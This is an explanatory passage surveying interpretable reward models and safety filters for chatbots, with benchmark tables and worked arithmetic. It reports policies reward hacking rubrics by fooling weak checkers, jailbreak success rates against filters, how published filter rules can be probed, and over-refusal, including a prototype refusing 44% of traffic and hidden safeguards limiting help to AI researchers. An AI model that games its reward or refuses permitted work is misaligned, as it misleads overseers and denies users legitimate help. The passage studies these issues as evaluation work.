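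The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, here the probability that a person prefers the chosen reply. If both replies get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

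Researchers call the chatbot trained on these scores the policy. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes single-number reward models as still standard, and warns that the number can hide which criterion decided a judgment.

### A reward that adds up features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put an SAE between the language model and the value head. They call the result SARM. They first trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that features would describe whole sentences. They then discarded all the layers above, froze the SAE's encoder, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of feature activations:

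$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

If a reply activates three features at 3, 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.9, its reward is 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 1.0. A reader can see that the third feature lowered the reward by 0.9. The weights come from training on ordinary preference pairs, so nobody has to rate replies feature by feature.

The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models tell better replies from worse ones.

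| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, lower half of an 8B model | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| Same design, encoder with random starting weights | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| SARM, lower three-quarters of a 3B model | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
| SARM, lower half of a 3B model | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (opaque) | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge (opaque) | – | 72.3 |

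The largest SARM scored higher than every opaque model that Zhang and colleagues listed, including one with 70 billion parameters. Its lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes mostly from one of the benchmark's six categories, Ties, which tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally correct answers. SARM scored 79.6 there and Skywork 71.7. Across the other five categories, SARM averaged 72.4 and Skywork 71.7. That 0.7-point lead could easily be chance, because changing the dictionary size in the 3B version of SARM moved its score between 62.5 and 63.9 with no clear pattern.

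The comparison also lacks a matched baseline, meaning an ordinary value head trained in the same way on the same pairs and the same middle-layer activations. Skywork-Llama-8B uses the full depth of its network, and its score comes from a public leaderboard. Starting from a trained dictionary instead of a random encoder adds about 5 points to this design's score. That result doesn't show what would happen without any dictionary, so a matched baseline could score higher or lower than this design.

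### How much of SARM a person can read

Zhang and colleagues capped the number of features active at once at 3/64 of the activation's length. For the 8B model, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each score can use up to 192 of about 65,000 features. Eight weights were already too many for people predicting apartment prices. The list could probably be shorter. On the 3B model, cutting the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the score only from 62.5 to 62.0. Zhang and colleagues didn't test fewer than 48, so nobody knows whether five or ten would be enough.

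The feature labels are also imprecise. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature as ethical considerations, but it also activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A negatively weighted feature for derogatory and offensive content activates on a mild joke about beer and sausages. A developer who relied on the first label would expect training to encourage ethical care, but it might also encourage polite closing lines.

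Retraining the layers below the encoder makes the readings even less reliable. The encoder is frozen, but the preference loss changes the activations it receives and doesn't penalize changes in a feature's meaning. This resembles training a concept bottleneck model with no penalty for wrong concepts. Zhang and colleagues wrote the labels after this training, so they describe the retrained model. But training may have combined several useful cues in one feature, and a short label would miss some of them.

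Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a person could edit the reward. When they multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, scores rose for good replies to safety prompts and hardly changed for other replies. Part of this result follows from the formula, since changing $w_i$ affects only replies that activate feature $i$. But the test also shows that the feature was active mainly in good replies to safety prompts, as it should be. They did not train a policy on SARM's scores.

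Several later projects apply SAEs to existing reward models, so they don't replicate SARM's result. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features that respond to formatting. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and splits its score into contributions from features to look for signs of cheating. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features and leaves monitoring those features during policy training to future work.

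### Learning from a thousand comparisons

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) include the matched baseline that SARM lacks. They leave the language model unchanged and look for SAE features that are active more often, or less often, on preferred replies than on rejected ones. They take the 128 strongest features of each kind and measure how far the model's activation points along each of the 256 feature directions. A small network, trained on about 1,000 labelled pairs for each task, turns these measurements into a score.

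The table shows how often the preferred reply got the higher score in three tests of safety and truthfulness on Gemma 2 9B. Only the input to the small network differs between rows.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

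Restricting the input to selected directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, but those inputs are less readable than they look. Liu and colleagues project the whole activation onto each feature's direction, which usually gives a nonzero number even when the encoder leaves the feature off, so the feature's label may not apply. Using the quantities that the labels do describe (bottom row) gives accuracy about 2 points below that of the full activation. Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on what the features meant.

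The final network's hidden layer of 512 units is another obstacle. It leaves no direction with a fixed weight, so raising one input could raise one reply's score and lower another's. Some inputs also have a doubtful connection to the task. Liu and colleagues list four features as directly associated with judging whether a statement is correct, including ones labeled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "Concluding or summarizing statements".

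SparseRM also beat most of the conventional reward models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs. With so few examples, a restricted model's lower estimation error can outweigh its lost flexibility. But the full-activation version, which also left the language model unchanged, did equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from training only a small network rather than from using SAE features.

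Liu and colleagues used both versions to filter training data for a policy. The policy wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and the reward model discarded pairs in which it scored the incorrect answer higher. Policies trained with SparseRM's filter scored 79.9%, 60.4% and 65.2% on the three tests, compared with 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9% for the full-activation filter. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions change less between the labelled examples and the policy's own writing. But each safety test had only 1,000 cases, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. Filtering is also a much weaker test of a reward model than training a policy to maximize its score.

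### Named concepts, and features that track something else

A reward model can start from names instead of searching for them. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one from ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One network scores the reply on each concept and another reads the prompt and sets the weights, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem:

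$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y).$$

Labelling every concept on every pair is expensive, so the researchers tested ways of choosing which labels to request. The best method requested the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. It raised concept accuracy faster than random choice, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. The main results compare labelling methods with one another, not with an opaque reward model.

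The flat preference accuracy is a little worrying, because one might expect better concepts to improve predictions if the reward depended on the concepts' meanings. Laguna and colleagues trained the concepts and the preferences jointly, which encourages leakage in other concept bottleneck models, so the "helpfulness" score may include other information that predicts the preferred reply. They suggest noisy preference labels as another possible explanation. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that also combines scores for named qualities, scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2, about 5 points below Skywork-Llama-8B, though that gap also reflects differences in training data.

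A feature can also separate good replies from bad ones for an unexpected reason. For *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues collected 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned high rewards during training and 1,000 that had earned low ones. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts and kept the features that best distinguished the two groups. On those features, the groups formed tight, separate clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means perfect separation. On all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005.

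Labeling the selected features "good reasoning" and giving them positive weights in a reward would be risky, because the high-reward texts also differed in format and length. Nearly all of them (99%) had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts, and the typical high-reward text was more than twice as long. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70, and one using counts of words and phrases reached 0.83. An SAE trained on ordinary text, without sorting by reward, didn't separate the groups at all.

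Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the features don't track reasoning quality. The 0.70 figure varied a lot between test samples, and removing answer and structure words barely affected the word-counting classifier, so the groups must differ in other ways too. Even so, a policy rewarded for these features could improve its score by writing at length and boxing an answer, even if the answer was wrong.

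### Rewards written as rules

Developers can avoid guessing what a feature means by writing the criteria themselves. An early example from OpenAI is Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke a policy for handling unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judges the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a linear formula with about 20 weights turned the probabilities into a score. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop. They added this score to that of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

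$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i.$$

In a human evaluation, the policy trained with the rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of replies and needless refusals in 97.0%. The corresponding figures for a policy trained on human safety ratings were 100% and 84.7%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two measures, was 97.1 for the policy trained with the rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings. A policy trained only for helpfulness already scored 95.8.

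Whether the rules did better therefore depends on how a developer weighs unsafe replies against needless refusals. The human annotators had also supplied too few examples of bad refusals at first, so after the first training run the policy refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues fixed the data before the final comparison, but better ratings might have narrowed the gap further.

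Only part of this reward is readable, because the helpfulness score and the language model that checks the statements are both opaque. In one test, Mu and colleagues dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and relied on the rules alone, which slightly increased needless refusals. Checking the statements accurately also requires a capable model. Their largest model judged them correctly 94% of the time and their smallest only 44%.

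### Checklists and rubrics against opaque rewards

More recent methods use a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each prompt. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 requests in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). The checklist for a request to translate a greeting into Spanish covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is complete and accurate. A large language model rates the response on each item from 0 to 100, a small program checks items such as word counts, and the reward is a weighted average of the scores.

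They used several rewards to choose between the replies in each pair, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the choices, and tested the result on five benchmarks. The first three measure whether a model follows explicit requirements, and the last two measure general quality.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77 | 78 | 71 | 51 | 34 |
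| Checklist | 79 | 84 | 75 | 55 | 36 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75 | 76 | 70 | 51 | 29 |
| Skywork (opaque, 27B) | 76 | 82 | 70 | 55 | 45 |

The comparison with the same judge is the cleanest because both rewards use the same language model and nearly the same instructions. Splitting the judgment into readable items improved results on every benchmark, so requiring readable items didn't reduce effectiveness in this comparison. Compared with Skywork, checklist rewards gave better results on following requirements, which are what checklists contain, but much worse results on AlpacaEval.

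How well a rubric works also depends heavily on who writes it and how. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 8B policy on medical questions with several rewards. They measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of a stronger version of Qwen3, and how the policy scored on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
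|---|---|---|
| Opaque reward model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Opaque, with added examples from a stronger model | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| First-draft rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

First-draft rubrics did worse than the opaque model, and refined rubrics did better. To refine a rubric, a language model compared two excellent answers and added criteria that distinguished them. In one case, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. In the terms used for steering, the first draft's problem was selection error, because the missing criteria were easy to put into words once the language model had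 compared good answers.

The rubrics had some advantages unrelated to readability. GPT-4.1 both wrote them and judged the final answers, though it also labelled the opaque reward model's training pairs. GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria during training, while the opaque model was built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger opaque model might have matched the rubrics' results.

### What training does to a readable reward

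A reward's accuracy at ranking replies is a poor predictor of how well it will work in training. On the hard chat, safety and reasoning sections of the original RewardBench, Skywork scored 90, 93 and 98, while Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists scored 81, 71 and 89. But training with the checklists produced the better policy on all three instruction-following benchmarks.

One reason is that training changes which replies the reward has to judge. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it, the ideal result of training is

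$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that scores 0.4 higher than another becomes $e^4$, or about 55, times more likely relative to it. The trained policy therefore writes mostly replies near the top of the scale, so scoring mistakes among these replies matter far more than mistakes among poor ones. *Chasing the Tail* reports that first-draft rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66% of pairs from a weak model but on only 40% from a strong one, with ties counted as errors. The most refined rubrics reached 70% and 48%. Policies trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

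*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a policy can exploit a rubric. The policy can fool the model that checks the criteria, or satisfy the criteria and neglect everything else. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong checker, and had three leading models regrade the answers.

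To measure fooling, they took the criteria that the checker newly marked as satisfied by the policy and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical errors were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

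Even with the strong checker, judges' preferences on medical questions depended on whether they used the rubric. Judges who used it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while those without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges were language models, but all three agreed on the direction of the changes.

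This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 9% went to checking truth or penalizing unwanted content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that an additive rubric gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. If a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care scores the same as a reminder to drink water, a policy is likely to learn the reminder first. HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward the presence of content, so part of the refined rubrics' lead on that test may reflect fuller answers more than better ones.

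Developers can repair some of these faults because they can see the criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed early on that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to address the request directly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, which makes any one loophole less reliable. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training starts.

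*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely fails to capture some possible true reward. The survey uses the proof to argue against single-number rewards, but it applies at least as directly to rubrics. The proof doesn't show how much of what people want from an answer is missing from a good rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues make the more practical point that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer can mislead.

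Policies exploit opaque rewards too. *RubricArmor* reviews older experiments in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a better reward model. Readable rewards could be more vulnerable because anything missing from the list doesn't affect the score, while people comparing whole replies may penalize a flaw that nobody thought to write down. They could also be less vulnerable, because an opaque model can pick up accidental cues that no one would put in a rubric. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Chasing the Tail* tracks an opaque reward over the same long training runs, so their results can't show which kind is more vulnerable. A direct test would train copies of one policy against each kind of reward, with graders of equal strength, and compare the quality of their answers at equal distances from the starting policy. If quality peaked lower under the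 rubric, the difference would be a loss of effectiveness from making the reward readable, which no test of ranking accuracy can detect.

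## Rules and trained classifiers as filters

Developers can base filters on written rules, as they can rewards. For example, a developer might write a rule to block requests for help with purifying restricted chemicals. What a reader learns from the rule depends on how the filter uses it.

If the rule is the filter's mechanism, a program applies it directly. For example, the program might block every message that contains both the name of a restricted chemical and a word beginning with "purif". The filter's specification, parts and mechanism are then all readable, if the list of conditions is short enough to follow.

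The rule can instead be an instruction to a language model, which reads it together with the message and returns a verdict. People can then read the instruction but not how the model applies it. The model can write out its reasons, but they may not be what produced the verdict.

Developers can also use the rule as a specification for training data. A language model writes many messages that break the rule and many that don't, and developers train a classifier to tell them apart. Again, only the rule is readable. The finished classifier doesn't use it, so editing the rule has no effect until someone retrains the classifier.

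People can easily mistake a written rule for an enforced one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for a coding agent. By the paper's strict standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching built-in control, and the rest worked only if the model followed them.

### Why a small rise in false positives matters

A filter's true positive rate is the share of harmful messages that it blocks, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the filter has a true positive rate of 95%:

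| False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The last column is the filter's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

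Because $\pi$ is tiny, the result depends mostly on $f$. Raising the true positive rate from 95% to 99% would stop four more harmful requests, while raising the false positive rate by 0.1 points would block 1,000 more harmless ones. A developer might accept that trade to stop someone building a weapon, but probably not to stop a rude reply.

Most filters can catch more harmful messages if the developer makes them more sensitive, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. The effectiveness lost by requiring a filter to be readable is therefore the true positive rate of the best unrestricted filter minus that of the best readable one, at the same false positive rate.

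### Pattern rules and new phrasings

Pattern rules work best when their target has a fixed form. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. One tool it describes finds phone numbers and email addresses by matching patterns of characters.

Harmful requests have no fixed form, and harmless ones often use the same words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes a policy on chemical weapons that lists purification and scaling up production as harmful, but "Purification of natural gas" and "Scaling up production of agriculture" as harmless. A filter that looked only for the shared words would block all of these. Longer patterns could separate these cases, but pattern rules can't express what someone wants the information for.

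According to the survey, pattern rules need few resources and are easy to understand, but may fail against techniques that don't match a known pattern. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because the survey's experiments did not include a plain keyword filter. They tested two fairly simple defences against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B.

A perplexity filter blocks a prompt if a language model assigns its wording too low a probability. It let through every attempt from eight of nine kinds of attack, and 62% of attempts from the ninth, which produces unreadable text. The threshold was lenient, so a stricter one might have blocked more. SmoothLLM, which the survey classes as rule-based, makes random changes to copies of a prompt and checks the replies for keywords. Attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no filter (23.7%), but one kind of attack accounts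 for the whole increase.

The best defence on average was a version of GuardReasoner, a language model trained to reason before it judges, which cut the attack success rate to 13.5%. But trained filters can also fail against new techniques. Against one attack that adapts over several turns, the success rate was 92% with GuardReasoner and 91% without a filter.

### Logical rules over SAE features

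A filter can close the vocabulary gap by applying the same readable logic to concepts inside the model instead of to words. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built such a filter, LLMSymGuard, which they later renamed ConceptGuard.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,500 harmful prompts, had 8,192 features, but only 473 were active enough to be useful. Of those, 339 responded to things like punctuation and stock phrases. One fired on the word "here" in an opening that all the prompts shared. The remaining 134 responded to meaningful content, such as crime and ways of evading the police.

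A feature counts as firing if its activation exceeds a threshold, which in most of the best versions was about three standard deviations above the feature's average activation. The rules combine these yes-or-no facts. Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate.

| Filter | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | F1 |
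|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% | 0.654 |
| At least 8 features fire | 82.8% | 41.2% | 0.739 |
| At least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% | 0.786 |
| All 134 features fire | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% | 0.351 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0% | 0.563 |

The rule that blocks a prompt if any feature fires is the easiest to explain, but it blocks nearly everything. With 134 features, small error rates add up. If features fired independently, each would need only a 1.8% chance of firing on a harmless prompt to produce the 91.2% in the table:

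$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{134} \approx 0.91.$$

To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.05%, each feature would have to fire on fewer than one in 250,000 harmless prompts. Any long list of rules joined by "or" has this problem, even if every rule on it is sensible.

Requiring eight features to fire on the same token gave the best result, with an F1 well above those of the two baselines. But the baselines are weak. Both use models with only a billion parameters, and one is just the chatbot's own tendency to refuse, not a dedicated filter. They also blocked far fewer harmless prompts, so the comparison isn't at equal false positive rates. A more sensitive setting for Llama Guard might have narrowed or closed the gap.

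F1 also makes the rules look better than they are because half of the test prompts were harmful. In the earlier example of a million requests, the best rule would catch 79 harmful requests but block about 216,000 harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot also tried many settings and reported the best for each rule, which tends to overstate how well a filter will do on new prompts.

The filter is less readable than its logic suggests because its features are ambiguous. Every one of the 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to the broad category "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The best rule uses this overlap by detecting tokens on which many ambiguous features fire together. Someone whose message it blocked could learn which eight features fired, but not what any of them specifically meant. The filter that performed poorly in this experiment therefore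 only partly meets the definition of readable. A later layer of a larger model might provide clearer features, and Aswal and Hudelot present their work as a proof of concept.

### Classifiers trained from a written policy

Anthropic trains its filters on data generated from written rules. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories. A language model writes requests and replies for each category, and the researchers augment these with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They then train one classifier to judge the user's message and another to judge the reply as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through.

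The researchers tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to people who could get past it. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a single method that got answers to all ten test questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical.

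An improved version blocked over 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. It increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. The false positive rate was 1.5% on easy chemistry questions but 26% on hard ones, so the filter would probably block professional chemists far more often than students.

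Sharma and colleagues also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the filter, without training it for the task. The trained classifiers caught more jailbreaks, refused less real traffic and cost less to run, although part of the saving came from using a smaller model. Neither kind of filter has readable parts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much effectiveness is lost by making a filter readable. It suggests that a policy can be more effective when used to produce training examples than when given to a model as an instruction.

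Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute the system needs and made it harder to defeat. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the reply together. They then added a first stage that uses little compute, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations.

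| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs about 1% as much computing as the chatbot itself and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the original's, 0.05% compared with 0.38% in 2025. The rate is about a third lower than that of the earlier design in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused even less often than the final one. The final system's figure for weaknesses is also uncertain, because it is based on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts.

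The probe is a dense vector of unlabeled weights. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, it has about 188,000 weights and needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. Its errors also overlapped less with the separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other, so averaging the probe's and classifier's scores caught jailbreaks that either one missed. The unreadable probe therefore made the system more effective and reduced the computation it needed. The researchers cite classifiers built from SAE features but don't compare their probe with one, so the experiment can't show whether a readable probe would have done as well.

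Other policies are far too long for anyone to keep in mind. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose policy has 2,416 subcategories of harmful content. The classifier returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the category that scored highest.

A readable specification helps people correct a filter. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution, with advice from outside experts, to describe harmless uses in detail. After retraining, about 85% fewer biology queries went to the weaker model. Some of that reduction came from a decision to allow more requests that were probably harmless, rather than from clearer rules.

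People may not be able to predict a filter's decisions even from a detailed policy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, as a safety margin, the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding requests. Anthropic has since published a list of what these classifiers should and shouldn't block. It expects many low-risk security requests to pass but acknowledges that the classifiers still block a large fraction of them, so a programmer who reads the list can tell that a request is legitimate but not whether it will get through.

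### Guard models that read the policy

Retraining takes time, so some newer filters accept a written policy each time they run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that reason from a supplied policy and show their reasoning. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger one classified only 46.3% of cases correctly on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

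OpenAI recommends these models for subtle topics with few labelled examples, where a good explanation matters more than speed. According to TechInformed, it also concedes that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks. A written policy therefore seems most useful when there is little labelled data for training a classifier.

Reasoning in text is also slow. *LPG* (2026) found that guard models that write out their reasoning took more than ten times as long. *Jev-Guard* (2026) shortens the process by arranging policies in a tree that people can edit. The model first finds the branch that applies and then judges the message under that policy, which takes 240 milliseconds on average. It judged 93.7% of 7,033 cases correctly and found the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time. So in about 7% of cases, someone who looked up the policy behind a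 decision would find the wrong one.

Another option is to split the policy into separate questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes running a guard model on each social media post once for each of the ten types of harm in Bluesky's policy. A moderator can then see ten named scores instead of one verdict, but each post takes ten runs of the model.

A guard model may not follow the policy it is given. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Gen receives the policy as context but keeps its own fixed safety categories. An operator could delete a rule and see little change in what the filter blocks. The training data for *DynaGuard* (2025) include 40,000 different policies, which should teach a model to use whichever one it receives. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard model whose rules operators can narrow, widen or add to while it is in use. Operators can test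 any such model by changing one rule and checking whether verdicts change only for messages the rule covers.

### What published rules give away

Publishing a filter's rules can make it less effective in a way that tests on a fixed set of prompts don't measure. Anyone who reads a rule learns what it covers, and therefore what it leaves out. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests from people who don't know its rules but 60% from people who do, publishing the rules lowers the block rate by 30 percentage points among people who read them, even though the filter hasn't changed.

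How much effectiveness a filter loses when its rules are published depends on how it uses them. Anyone who reads a filter's full list of patterns can predict every decision it will make, whereas readers of a constitution used to train a classifier learn which topics the developer cares about but not the exact boundary, which is set by the classifier's weights. Publication therefore probably weakens the most readable filters the most.

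Anthropic faced a version of this problem with Fable 5, which originally had safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. After complaints, the company made them visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic argued that hidden safeguards could be narrower and have very few false positives. It still called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic had only agreed to show users when a safeguard acted, and in some cases why, so even this limited openness seems to have made the safeguards less accurate. The company gave no figures for the size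 of this effect.

The usual reply is that secrecy is weak protection, because people can gradually work out what a filter blocks from its refusals, and a determined attacker has more time for this than an ordinary user. Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the system was built and which answers had succeeded, and the prototype still held up. However, it also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes that result less impressive. The researchers left some details out of their paper for security reasons, so they evidently saw some value in secrecy.

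Cryptographers design ciphers on the assumption that an attacker knows everything except the key. A trained classifier's weights are loosely similar to a key, since they can stay private when the policy is public. A keyword list has no equivalent, because its rules are the whole filter. Its developer could tell users which category a blocked message fell into and show the exact patterns only to an auditor, but then the people whose messages are blocked could not read the filter.

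## What an auditor gains from a readable intervention

An auditor who can see every rule in a filter still needs a use for them. Auditing a control involves four tasks: checking what the control is for, predicting what it will do, finding its errors, and contesting or changing what it does. The tasks need different kinds of readability, as a control against flattery shows:

| Task | Question about the control | What has to be readable |
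|---|---|---|
| Check the purpose | Does it target all praise or only unearned praise? | The specification |
| Predict the behaviour | Will it stop the chatbot from encouraging a nervous student? | The mechanism, or labels that correctly describe effects |
| Find errors | Why did this flattering reply get through? | The parts, with accurate labels |
| Contest or change | Did it break its own rule, and which part should we edit? | The specification, to contest; parts that respond to edits as labelled, to change |

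An auditor can test a control whether or not it is readable, so the benefit of readable parts is what reading them adds to testing. If a dense vector has a written purpose, an auditor can check what it is for and object when its behaviour doesn't match that purpose. The auditor can also predict its behaviour from past tests and find errors by trying many prompts. But the vector's numbers don't show what it will do, why it failed or which part to edit.

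### When a part's contribution differs from its effect

Reward models look like a good place to read instead of test, because the score is a sum. Each layer of the network has two blocks, and each block adds something to the running activation. If $w$ is the weight vector of the value head, $h_0$ the starting activation and $b_k$ what block $k$ adds, then, apart from a normalization step and a constant,

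$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{64} w^\top b_k.$$

Each term in the sum is one block's contribution to the score. An auditor can't rank the blocks by importance from these terms alone, because later blocks depend on earlier ones. Suppose block 1 contributes 0.1 and also supplies information that block 2 needs for its contribution of 5. Removing block 1 then lowers the score by 5.1.

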